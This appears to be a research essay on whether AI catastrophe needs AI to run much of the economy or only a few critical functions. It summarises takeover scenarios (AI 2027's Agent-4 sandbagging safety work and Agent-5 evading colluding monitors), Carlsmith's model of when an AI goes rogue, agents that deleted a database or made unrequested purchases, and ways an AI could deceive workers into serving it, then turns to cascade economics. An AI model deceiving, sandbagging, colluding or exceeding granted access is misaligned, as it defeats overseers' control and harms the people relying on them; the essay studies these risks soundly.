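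Training has given Agent-4 aims its makers didn't intend, and it is secretly sabotaging some of the research meant to expose them. Its monitors notice that it does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests that it was underperforming on purpose and the noise interfered. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3. But the Chinese rival is two months behind, and a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. The older models that are supposed to watch Agent-5 are either too weak to understand it or colluding with it, and Agent-5 itself designed much of the monitoring system. Control therefore passes to a successor through AI research while the checks on that research fail.

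In the scenario *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Machines don't yet run the army or the factories. The AI, Agent-5, avoids an open coup because people could probably still shut it down. But they lack the will to try, since Agent-5 is the adviser they trust most and gives them no reason to. AI gains control of armed force the following year, when Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons. Robot production then reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary of the scenario, puts the automation of most of the economy at around 2029.

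In this story, humans lose control at least a year before AI runs most of the economy, and before AI has an army. That fits Christiano's view of the timing better than it fits Shulman's emphasis on force. The story is also a possible counterexample to the breadth claim, but a weaker one than it first appears, because AI use is already broad, as in Clerkland. Only a few places depend on AI deeply, but OpenBrain releases a cheap model in July 2027 that can do many remote jobs, and companies nearly stop hiring programmers. By December, business, government and the media are using a range of AI products.

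The other ending of AI 2027 shows that delegating AI research is not enough by itself to make a catastrophe irreversible. According to the scenario's summary, this ending begins with the same misaligned AI, but OpenBrain slows down, brings in outside researchers and switches to designs that people can monitor. People can therefore still take back control of AI research in October 2027, even though it is already deeply delegated. In the race ending, they can no longer do so once the same family of systems also has the government's confidence. The happier ending leaves a small committee with power over humanity's fate, and the summary warns, as Davidson and his co-authors do, that such a group could use loyal AI to keep its power without relying on the law, the public or its former allies.

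The scenario in AI 2027 depends a good deal on persuasion. AI 2027 maintains that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. I would expect that to be too little, but my expectation is not evidence either way.

Typical lobbyists often lose, and in the story this one would be working for a company that 60% of Americans disapprove of, soon after a whistleblower has told the *New York Times* that the company's AI is out of control. The story is also presented as one of many possible futures. It shows that the sequence is coherent, which is enough to challenge a claim that it is impossible, but it gives little evidence of how likely the sequence is.

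### Small forces in history

People who think a small AI force could prevail often cite conquests of the early sixteenth century. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, captured harbours on the main Indian Ocean trade routes for Portugal, a small kingdom poorer than the states it was dealing with. He took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, among others, but didn't try to conquer India or Persia. Portugal used the harbours to make other people's ships buy passes.

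Portugal's is the historical case closest to holding a chokepoint function. A tiny force took money from a trade it could never have run itself, because many merchants found it easier to pay than to fight. But the large inland states went on governing themselves, and some of the trade went around the Portuguese. Portugal eventually lost the ports, Hormuz to a Persian army with English ships in 1622 and Malacca to the Dutch in 1641. It had drawn an income from its chokepoints for about a century, but it never came close to permanent control over everyone who used them.

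Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a chapter of a history textbook, describes how Francisco Pizarro's men ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa while his army of about forty thousand was stationed nearby. They collected a huge ransom, executed him in 1533 and marched on Cuzco. His capture did so much damage because much of the empire's command ran through him.

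Yet the few hundred Spaniards had help. The chapter lists historians' explanations, including the conquerors' boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within the two empires that brought them local allies. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* adds smallpox, which killed thousands in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521 and badly weakened its army. Comparing the number of Spaniards with the population they conquered is therefore misleading. The lesson that applies best to AI is that a small force can win by recruiting one side of an existing quarrel, which an AI system could also do.

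In 1917 the Bolsheviks took Petrograd by occupying its telephone exchange, bridges and railway stations, among other places. A few chokepoints were enough to take the capital, but keeping the country took several years of civil war and an army of millions.

These cases are also a biased sample, because small forces that attacked something large and lost are less famous. And the conquered already produced most of what the conquerors needed. Any farming society could feed Pizarro's men, but AI needs advanced chips, which only a specialised workforce spread over many countries can make.

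### Power, chips and repair

The main objection, and the basis for the claim that AI must run much of the economy, is that an army, a laboratory and some data centres still need people to supply power, make chips and do repairs. If everyone vanished tonight, power grids would probably fail within days or weeks. A few machines might keep running on solar panels and scavenged parts, but they would have to learn to make new chips before the old ones wore out.

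In an interview with Collier, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that have the mines, factories, chip plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing in number without human labour. Such systems would continue to operate even if a plague killed everyone. Her definition is close to the self-sufficient set with $K$ empty, and no existing AI comes near meeting it.

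Until then, a system that held only a few functions would have to keep people working for it. Deception is the easiest method, since people who don't know what they are working for have no reason to resist. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments build robot factories because each believes it is in an arms race with the other. The system could also pay people. In the same scenario, many displaced workers take very highly paid jobs in the new industrial zones, where Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Even a worker who suspected the truth might take the job, since one refusal would change nothing.

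If everyone knew what had happened, Fortland's machines would have to resort to coercion. Coercion works better for mining and routine maintenance than for chip-making, where sabotage is hard to tell from careful work. It also wouldn't reach workers in other countries. In August 2027 of the story, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, still makes more than 80% of American AI chips, so machines that controlled only the American army would have to conquer Taiwan or trade with it.

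None of these methods has to work forever if the AI system can use the time to automate the industries it needs. Kokotajlo and his co-authors suggest that a robot economy run by superintelligent AI could double in size in about a year, partly by comparison with a modern car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. That comparison favours a short estimate, because a tonne of car is much easier to make than a tonne of chip-making equipment. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also suggests about a year, and says the main difficulty is getting robots to build more robots and chip plants.

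Other estimates are much longer, although they count from today rather than from a seizure of power. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers AI self-sufficiency plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her, suggests it could take 50 years or more, citing slow progress in robotics and self-driving cars, according to a brief news summary by PulseAugur, *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*.

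The length of this period matters because people could break free at any time during it. Suppose they have a 10% chance of doing so each year. The system then has a 90% chance of keeping control for one year, a 35% chance for ten years, and about a 0.5% chance for fifty years. The 10% is invented, and the real figure would change as the system strengthened its control or its equipment wore out. But someone who expects automation to take a year should find the critical-functions claim much more convincing than someone who agrees with Lee.

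So an AI system would still need to run much of the economy at a later stage, at least if it means to outlive humanity. According to the forum post on robotic infrastructure, the machines' industry would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy. Ajeya Cotra describes an even later milestone, at which people would be worse than useless at any physical task and every country would rely wholly on an automated military. She writes that taking over the world would then be trivial for AI systems.

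But the breadth claim is that AI must run much of the economy before a catastrophe becomes irreversible. If people had already lost any realistic chance of stopping Agent-5 by December 2027, the automation of the economy in 2029 was a consequence of their defeat, not a condition for it. If they still had a good chance in 2028, when human workers were building the factories, the story is consistent with the breadth claim. The dispute therefore depends on whether people would notice in time and act together while the machines still needed them.

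Two kinds of catastrophe don't fit this pattern. In the first, a human ruler with a loyal machine army might never automate the rest of the economy, and instead rely on subject workers indefinitely. For the regime to be permanent, the chance of a successful revolt would have to fall almost to zero, since even a 0.1% chance each year would leave it only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. The second is a system that kills people without needing to outlast them, either because it malfunctions or because its aims don't include its own survival. It needs no mines, chip plants or repair robots of its own, so the objection about power, chips and repair doesn't apply to it.

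## What published risk arguments assume about delegation

Nearly every published account of AI catastrophe describes a world that uses AI widely, but the argument may not depend on that breadth. Breadth is a premise only if the conclusion wouldn't follow without it; otherwise it is background. Some authors hardly mention breadth because it is irrelevant to their argument. The same test applies to depth.

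Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and his co-authors describe it, depends on AI replacing human labor broadly, since a state that still needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to serve them. *AI 2027* doesn't depend on this. Without the cheap model that puts programmers out of work, Agent-5 would still have its hold on AI research and the government. But this comparison shows only what each argument relies on. An author may leave out broad delegation because catastrophe doesn't require it, or because they didn't consider who would do work such as repairing power stations.

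### Starting from AI everywhere

Bales (2025) states this assumption most openly, in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He says he will assume rather than argue that AI will have a central role in the economy, matter more in war and diplomacy, and take part in research. He also leaves out the usual elements of a takeover story. At the start of his scenario, no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and no AI agent has limitless aims.

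A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales breaks his model into three claims:

- HARMS: AI will do several distinct kinds of harm.
- INTERACTION: together these will do far more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: the total will be large enough to cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

If $h_i$ is the harm that the *i*-th kind would do alone and *H* is the harm they do together, INTERACTION says that

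$$H \gg \sum_i h_i.$$

The argument depends heavily on this claim, because the individual harms can be small on the scale of civilisation. Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The other harms he lists include surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth.

He argues that they multiply because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality produces people who see no way into the elite except by overthrowing it. Repeated disasters use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people with private doctors and gated homes feel less of the damage, so they have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

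Much of this would still apply in a world that used little AI. A criminal gang can attack a hospital or flood an election with lies even when hardly anyone has delegated anything to AI. Mass unemployment does require widespread use of AI, and so does one of the three pathways by which Bales thinks a polycrisis could end in existential catastrophe. In that pathway, which he calls systemic control loss, the most powerful groups hand most of their decisions to AI, much as in Kulveit's and Christiano's accounts of drift. His second pathway, extreme concentration of power, could begin with a few people who had the best AI and an automated army. The third is takeover by AI, which he thinks a polycrisis would make easier.

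Bales sets aside the benefits of AI and the interactions that would reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident leading to careful regulation. He therefore describes a route to catastrophe but does not estimate how likely it is.

Kasirzadeh sets her scenario of accumulating harms in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices have spread into almost every part of daily life. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Networks of hijacked household devices can attack power grids. Yet her definition of accumulative risk requires only that smaller disruptions build up until society can no longer absorb a shock. Without the job losses, the scenario would still include cyberattacks, fake videos and surveillance, though a society with steady work might absorb more of them.

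Her decisive path, on which a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster, assumes that AI has a wider reach than it does on her accumulative path. She writes that modern infrastructure is extensively connected to the superintelligence, so disruption spreads quickly and can reach every important system. More computing power makes the superintelligence more capable, which helps it get more computing power, and nothing slows this cycle down. On the accumulative path, each AI system affects only a cluster of institutions, and the damage comes from the clusters interacting.

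Kasirzadeh's decisive path assumes that a superintelligence could reach most systems, which is a much weaker condition than society depending on it to run them. A control room, for example, can be connected to the internet while people make every decision in it.

### Deployment without breadth

The easiest argument to check is the one by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, because he numbers his premises. In shortened form, they are that by 2070:

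1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems will make plans, and will understand what power would let them do.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
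4. Some deployed systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole argument is the product

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{6} P(i \mid 1, \dots, i-1).$$

Joseph Carlsmith's report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. He put the result at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. The second, third and fourth premises involve deployment, and if nobody deployed the systems he describes, the product would be zero. His argument therefore depends on deployment, but it doesn't show that every AI catastrophe would, since he says he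 is examining only one version of the worry.

Carlsmith doesn't say in any of his six premises how many functions AI must run, but he expects deployment to spread and explains why with a story about chimpanzees. Scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about people and would seize power if it got them more food. When a pandemic comes, somebody will want them to design a vaccine. Candidates who refuse their help will lose to those who accept it. As more people use the chimpanzees in more ways, the chimpanzees get more chances to seize power.

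Broad delegation comes closest to being a premise when Carlsmith asks whether people could correct the problem. He calls the human position "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and also control most scientific, technological and economic growth. People could still be in trouble if this condition weren't met. The condition also concerns growth, and AI could control most growth while controlling much less of the whole economy. If an economy grew by 3% a year and AI produced all of the increase but nothing else, people would still produce about three quarters of total output after ten years.

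Carlsmith also lists ways a system could gain power, such as hacking computers, making or stealing money, influencing politics, and paying, deceiving or threatening people into working for it. The list also includes taking over automated factories, weapons and power grids, which he thinks would be easier for an AI to control than ones that need human labour, and may be much more common in the future. Widespread automation would therefore help the AI, but the argument doesn't depend on it. He gives the list partly to show how hard it can be for a system that seeks power to get it. A chip plant costs billions and is difficult to hide, and a system that beats the best individual may still lose to a well-equipped organisation.

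Carlsmith's argument allows for deployment anywhere, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) put great weight on where an AI system is deployed. Their playbook on loss of control, from the research organisation Apollo Research, rates the deployment context, which combines the system's environment with the job it does there. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe harm and complexity or lack of time makes it likely to escalate. An AI that transcribes old documents in a military archive is in the same environment as one that helps to pick targets, but only the second context is high-stakes.

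Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development, which is close to the list behind the critical-functions claim. The rating doesn't depend on how many other sectors use AI. They would refuse some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. In the others, they would limit the AI's affordances (the tools and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (what it may do with them). For instance, an AI could have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not publish them.

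The playbook gives stronger evidence that these functions are dangerous than that losing control of them would be irreversible. Stix and colleagues assessed 40 published scenarios and found 12 concrete enough to place on a graph of severity against persistence. They class eight of these as "bounded", meaning that people could contain the damage, perhaps with heavy losses, and four as "strict", meaning permanent and of the greatest severity, such as extinction. In one bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance, but recovery is slow. The counts reflect what writers have imagined, so they don't show how likely each outcome is. The playbook also leaves out disempowerment because its severity is so uncertain.

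The paper also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable AI needs only a catalyst, either misaligned aims or an ordinary malfunction, to cause a loss of control. It argues that economic and military competition will probably bring society to this state, and that most paths from there eventually end badly. An AI puts society in this state if it has enough access and capability to cause a loss of control, or if it could acquire that access by itself, so society could become vulnerable even if people never delegated that access.

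### Capability in place of delegation

An AI that could take whatever access it wanted would still need a reason to do so. Carlsmith returned to this question in 2025, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He argues that an AI goes rogue only if it acts on plans, cares about results far enough ahead for power to be useful, and prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. He compares the AI to an employee who can keep her job or try to steal $10 million with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how well she likes her job.

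His essay has no formula, but the comparison extends the earlier toy model of a joint takeover. Let *p* be the chance of success, *A* the value the AI puts on the power it would win, *I* how much it minds what it must do to win it, *F* how much it minds failing, and *S* the value of carrying on as before. It goes rogue if

$$p(A - I) - (1 - p)F > S.$$

Suppose *A* is 30, *I* is 5, *F* is 40 and *S* is 10. The AI then goes rogue only if it thinks its chance of success, *p*, is above about 77%. As *p* approaches 1, fear of failure stops mattering. If the AI also has many routes to power, it can choose one it hardly minds taking, which shrinks *I*. The AI then goes rogue if *A* is larger than *S*, so even a slight preference for power is enough.

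Carlsmith thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk gets its force from an extreme case, in which an AI has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. That case doesn't depend on how much people have already delegated to AI.

Delegation can also raise *p*. Giving the AI in this example an army might raise its chance of success from 50% to 80% without making it any cleverer, and a much cleverer AI might have an 80% chance with no army at all. Bales similarly argues that if powerful people have already given AI systems a lot of power during a polycrisis, those systems can take the rest with less ability and less appetite for risk. Capability and delegation are therefore partial substitutes, and how much delegation is dangerous depends on the AI.

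Carlsmith doubts that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage, because it would arrive in a world where many slightly weaker AI systems were already at work, some of them guarding it. But he expects that restraining it would take a great deal of labour from AI nearly as capable as itself, so people would depend on AI to watch AI. If the guards colluded with the system they were guarding, or if each of them separately stopped taking instructions, he thinks the situation would look "quite dire". This scenario requires people to rely heavily on AI for one function, the supervision of other AI, but doesn't require AI to run much of the economy.

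Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if enough of them had that aim. He estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Three hundred million copies would equal roughly 8% of the world's workforce. They could make money, recruit human allies and set up servers in places where people couldn't easily switch them off.

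The copies don't have to hold any particular function for this to work, so broad delegation is not a formal premise. The argument probably still assumes it, because running hundreds of millions of copies is expensive and a company would do it only if it had work for them. A developer that ran a few thousand copies inside its own laboratory would have a much smaller problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the clearest statement that prior delegation is unnecessary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a sufficiently capable AI doesn't need anyone to put it in charge, because it can obtain money, computing power and human labour online, where buyers and sellers rarely have to meet. They also argue that it would behave well until it expected to win, like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's post.

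Yudkowsky and Soares could be right even if they can't say exactly what an AI would do. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Similarly, any list of critical functions includes only the weak points people have thought of, and a cleverer opponent might find others. If so, guarding the army, the grid and the laboratories would protect only against attackers that think as people do.

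Their illustrative story does include broad automation. The AI escapes from its developer unnoticed but still needs human industry. It causes a deadly epidemic, and the survivors, short of workers, hand more and more work to AI and robots. Automation comes late in the story, as it does in *AI 2027*.

This argument relies on the word "sufficiently". Whatever obstacle a critic names, a defender can reply that a more capable system would get around it, which is close to true by definition if capability is unlimited. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that a system can be better than humans and still be far from arbitrarily capable, and that some science needs laboratories, physical experiments and time. Delegation would be unnecessary in practice only if AI became capable enough before people put it in charge of much. If companies and governments delegate faster than capability grows, a less capable system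 may get the chance to cause an irreversible catastrophe first, through the functions it already runs.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe in a society that had delegated nothing to it. The claim that AI must first run much of the economy would then be false, unless it were limited to catastrophes that come about through delegation. The claim that running a few critical functions is enough would be true but hardly worth making, because the AI would not need to be given any.

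### Access that nobody granted

AI agents already do things that nobody authorised. Stix and colleagues mention an agent that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to change the code, and they also cite OpenAI's Operator, which bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Both agents misused access they already had. Stix and colleagues class such events as "deviations", which do limited harm and are easy to contain. An agent that took new access for itself would be a harder case, for example if a company were testing an agent's hacking skills and the agent got out of the test and into the systems of an outside firm that never agreed to take part.

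In that hypothetical case, the agent could have reached more than people had authorized it to, and a survey of the functions they had delegated to it would not list the outside firm. The playbook's state of vulnerability covers this case because it includes access an AI could acquire by itself. The case would also be a small version of Kasirzadeh's decisive path, which assumes that a system spreads through connections alone.

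If the firm noticed within days and shut the agent out, nobody would lose a service, because nobody there had relied on the agent to run anything.

Deep delegation gives an AI access to a function and makes people dependent on the AI, so they would suffer if they removed it. A break-in would give the AI the same access without delegation, but would not alone make anyone dependent on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a more capable system would keep its access secret. Carlsmith likewise expects fewer warnings as systems get better at predicting what people will detect. They may well be right, but a theory that predicts visible misbehaviour now and none later needs other evidence, such as tests of whether more capable models hide misbehaviour better.

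### The arguments compared

In the table below, an argument survives if its conclusion still follows without the assumption that AI runs much of the economy. This doesn't mean the conclusion is true. Most of the arguments that fail this test describe a gradual drift into catastrophe. Most arguments about AI seizing control survive, but they assume highly capable AI instead, and few explain in detail how the AI would get electricity and chips while people still produced both.

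| Argument | Route | Breadth assumed | Depth assumed | Does it survive without the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and co-authors: gradual disempowerment | Drift | Premise | Premise | No |
| Critch: production web | Drift | Premise, across a self-sufficient set of industries | Premise | No, though his separate "flash war" needs only the military |
| Christiano: influence-seeking systems | Breakdown, then seizure | Scenery | Premise: society can't recover if many systems fail together | Without breadth, perhaps; without depth, no |
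| Bales: polycrisis | Mixed | Premise, openly stated | Premise for systemic control loss only | Partly: harms from misuse remain |
| Kasirzadeh: accumulative risk | Breakdown | Scenery, except for the job losses | Scenery | Partly: a sturdier society might absorb the shocks |
| Kasirzadeh: decisive risk | Seizure | Premise for connection, not for dependence | Irrelevant | Without dependence, yes; without connection, doubtful |
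| Carlsmith: power-seeking (2021) | Seizure | Scenery | Deployment is a premise; its depth is left open | Without breadth, yes; without deployment, no |
| Carlsmith: later framework (2025) | Seizure | Irrelevant | Premise in the supervision of AI, unless one AI has a decisive advantage | Without breadth, yes; without depth, only if capability is extreme |
| Karnofsky: many copies | Seizure | Scenery, but hard to avoid in practice | Irrelevant | Yes, if somebody runs the copies anyway |
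| Davidson and co-authors: AI-enabled coups | Seizure by people | Irrelevant | Premise for soldiers and officials | Without breadth, yes; without depth, only if exclusive access to AI is enough |
| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Seizure | Scenery | Premise for AI research and government advice | Without breadth, probably; without depth, no |
| Stix and colleagues: loss of control | Breakdown or seizure | Irrelevant | Premise, unless AI can take access by itself | Without breadth, yes; without depth, only in that case |
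| Yudkowsky and Soares: sufficient capability | Seizure | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Yes, if AI becomes capable enough first |

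## How far a failure in one sector spreads to others

Losing the dispatcher would be a catastrophe for Gridland only if the power loss also ruined the functions that need electricity. Arguments about breakdown usually assume this kind of spread. Bales expects separate harms to multiply, and Christiano expects that society will eventually be unable to recover if many automated systems fail at once, but neither estimates how far the damage would spread. Economists and physicists have studied that question for decades, mostly without AI in mind. They have found that the failure of a tiny sector can bring down a large economy but usually doesn't.

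### Size and importance

The obvious measure of a sector's importance is its size, and a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 seems to support it. It applies to an efficient economy, meaning roughly one with competitive markets and no waste. Let $Y$ be total output, $A_i$ the productivity of sector $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the sector's sales divided by GDP. For small changes,

$$d\log Y = \sum_i \lambda_i \, d\log A_i.$$

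If a sector's sales equal 4% of GDP and its productivity falls by 1%, total output falls by about 0.04%. Sales include what firms sell to one another, so this calculation already gives extra weight to a sector that supplies many others, without requiring data on who supplies whom.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares two failures that would matter equally if judged by sales alone, since Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. Losing half the country's electricity would do more harm than Walmart closing half its shops, because people could buy the same goods from other shops but would have no other supply of electricity.

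Hulten's theorem holds only "to first order", meaning for small shocks. In a competitive market, the price of electricity reflects what buyers would pay for one more unit. If supply falls by 1%, they give up the uses they care about least, and the price is a fair measure of what they lose. If supply falls by half, they also have to give up uses for which they would have paid many times the old price. Baqaee and Farhi show that the theorem can badly understate the damage from large shocks, and that the error is worst when buyers can't easily replace the missing input.

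### Halving a small input

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is roughly the percentage by which firms shift from one input to another when the first becomes 1% more expensive relative to the second. An elasticity near zero means that firms must use the inputs in nearly fixed proportions. For example, a car needs four wheels, and a second engine doesn't make up for a missing wheel.

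The standard formula with a constant elasticity shows how much this matters. Let $\alpha$ be the input's share of total costs, $x$ the fraction of its normal supply that remains, and $\sigma$ the elasticity. If the supply of all other inputs is fixed, output relative to its normal level $\bar Y$ is

$$\frac{Y}{\bar Y} = \left[\alpha\, x^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

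Take an input with a 3% share and halve it, so that $\alpha = 0.03$ and $x = 0.5$.

- At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to $x^{\alpha}$. Output is $0.5^{0.03} = 0.979$ of normal, a fall of about 2%.
- At 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, and $0.5^{-1} = 2$. Output is $1/(0.03 \times 2 + 0.97) = 1/1.03 = 0.971$, a fall of about 3%.
- At 0.1, the inner exponent is −9, and $0.5^{-9} = 512$. The bracket comes to $0.03 \times 512 + 0.97 = 16.33$, and $16.33^{-1/9} = 0.733$. Output falls by about 27%.
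- As the elasticity approaches 0, output approaches whatever the scarcest input allows, which is half. It falls by 50%.

Hulten's rule estimates a 2% loss of output in every case. Baqaee and Farhi's main result is a correction term that accounts for substitution. At an elasticity of 0.1, it raises the estimate to about 8%, still far below the exact 27%, because the correction is also an approximation and halving an input is a very large shock. Hulten's rule works for small shocks even at this elasticity. Losing 1% of the input lowers output by 0.03%, and losing 10% lowers it by 0.5%.

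Most of the change happens in a narrow range of elasticities. The fall is about 9% at an elasticity of 0.2 and 40% at 0.05. Forecasting the damage would require a very precise estimate of the elasticity, which economists rarely have.

In the 27% case, losing half the input would also raise its price about a thousandfold relative to everything else, and spending on it would jump from 3% of income to 94%. Long before that, buyers would look harder for substitutes or the government would start rationing. Economists use this to check forecasts of huge output losses, because a model that predicts such a loss usually also predicts implausibly high spending on the scarce input. The check is less reassuring about the first hours of a failure, when no amount of money can get the input delivered.

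If the input disappears completely, the formula gives zero output at any elasticity of 1 or below. This overstates the loss, since people lived without electricity for most of history, though the population was far smaller and no city had ten million people.

### One firm or a whole sector, a day or a year

How easily buyers can replace lost output depends on how widely a failure strikes. Baqaee and Farhi note that different sectors tend to be hard to substitute for one another, while firms within a sector are easy to substitute. If one bakery's oven breaks, its customers can buy bread from another bakery, but if every bakery's oven breaks, other goods can't take the place of bread. So an AI failure at one power company might do little harm to the wider economy, while the same failure at every power company would do far more harm than the power sector's share of sales suggests.

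In their 88-sector simulation of the US economy, a large negative shock to oil and gas lowers total output much more than a similar shock to retail trade excluding cars, although the two sectors have about the same sales. This is because almost every other sector uses oil and gas, and because the industry buys relatively little from other sectors, so sending it more supplies does little to raise its output. In the same simulation, bad shocks do more harm than equally large good shocks do good. Ordinary ups and downs in single sectors can therefore add up to an occasional deep slump, even if no sector ever has an unusually bad year.

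Their historical example is less alarming. By Hulten's rule, the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.23%. Accounting for how hard oil is to replace raises the estimate to 0.61%. The rule therefore leaves out most of the damage, but even the higher estimate is well under 1% for perhaps the most famous supply shock of the century.

Elasticities also rise with time. A glassworks can't switch its furnace from gas to oil overnight, but it may be able to in a few months. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models an economy with short-run rigidity, in which Hulten's theorem fails and a shortfall in one sector can reduce GDP by more than that sector's share. In the long run, prices adjust and the theorem holds again. Damage therefore spreads most at the start. A society that gets through the first weeks faces an easier problem afterwards, as long as its people have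 had food and water.

### Networks that collapse abruptly

In these economic models, output shrinks smoothly as an input becomes scarcer. Physicists have studied a harsher case, in which each component either works or doesn't. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled two networks that depend on each other. Their example, based on a 2003 blackout in Italy, was a power grid controlled by computers and a computer network powered by the grid. During the blackout, failures passed back and forth between the two.

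Each node in network A relies on one node in network B, which relies on it in turn. The model then runs as follows:

1. Some nodes in A fail at random.
2. Any other node in A that no longer has a connection to A's largest surviving cluster also fails.
3. The partners of all these nodes in B fail.
4. Some of B's remaining nodes lose their connection to B's largest cluster and fail, along with their partners in A.
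5. This repeats until no more nodes fail.

Let $p$ be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, $k$ the average number of links per node, and $P$ the fraction still working at the end. If the links are random, the first equation below holds for a single network and the second for a coupled pair.

$$P = p\left(1 - e^{-kP}\right) \qquad\qquad P = p\left(1 - e^{-kP}\right)^2$$

The bracket is the chance that a node has a link to the working cluster. Coupling squares it, because a node needs such a link in both networks. With four links per node, the equations give these results:

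| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as nodes fail, until nothing is left. The coupled pair still has more than a third of its nodes working after 38% fail, but it collapses completely if 39% fail. People who judged the danger from earlier, smaller failures would get little warning.

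Real infrastructure differs from this model in ways that mostly make it sturdier. Nodes in the model have no batteries, spare suppliers or repair crews. In a second 2010 paper, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that if enough nodes can work without a partner, which is the model's version of fallback capacity, the abrupt collapse turns back into a gradual one. But the model also treats any connected node as a working node, whereas a real power line can be connected and overloaded.

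Coupling can even make a power grid less vulnerable. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali and colleagues (2017) used a more realistic model of how power flows through a grid. In all but the most extreme version of the model, closer coupling to a communication network helped because controllers could respond while a failure was still spreading. So Buldyrev and his colleagues showed that sudden collapse is possible in principle, but grid operators can't infer anything about their own grids from the 39% threshold.

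### An earthquake and a gas cut-off

The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in north-eastern Japan was close to a natural experiment, because it struck one region regardless of how its firms were doing or whom they traded with. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) traced the damage along supply chains to firms in the rest of the country. It spread to customers who were short of parts and to suppliers who had lost orders, and it reached firms that had no direct dealings with the region. An earlier version of the study found lower sales growth among firms up to three links down the chain from firms in the disaster area that went out of business.

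Carvalho and colleagues then used a model of production networks to estimate that the disaster and its aftermath lowered Japan's real GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the finding that losses spread along supply chains comes from the firms' own records. The losses spread far but were small relative to the national economy, perhaps partly because firms with partners in the disaster area tended to find new ones.

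The Russian gas cut-off of 2022 was a better test of the theory because economists had made a forecast beforehand. Germany had been getting about 55% of its gas from Russia. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether the country wanted to destroy its entire economy. Many people feared a cascade in which a lack of gas would reduce the supply of glass, then bottles, then medicine, and eventually harm hospitals.

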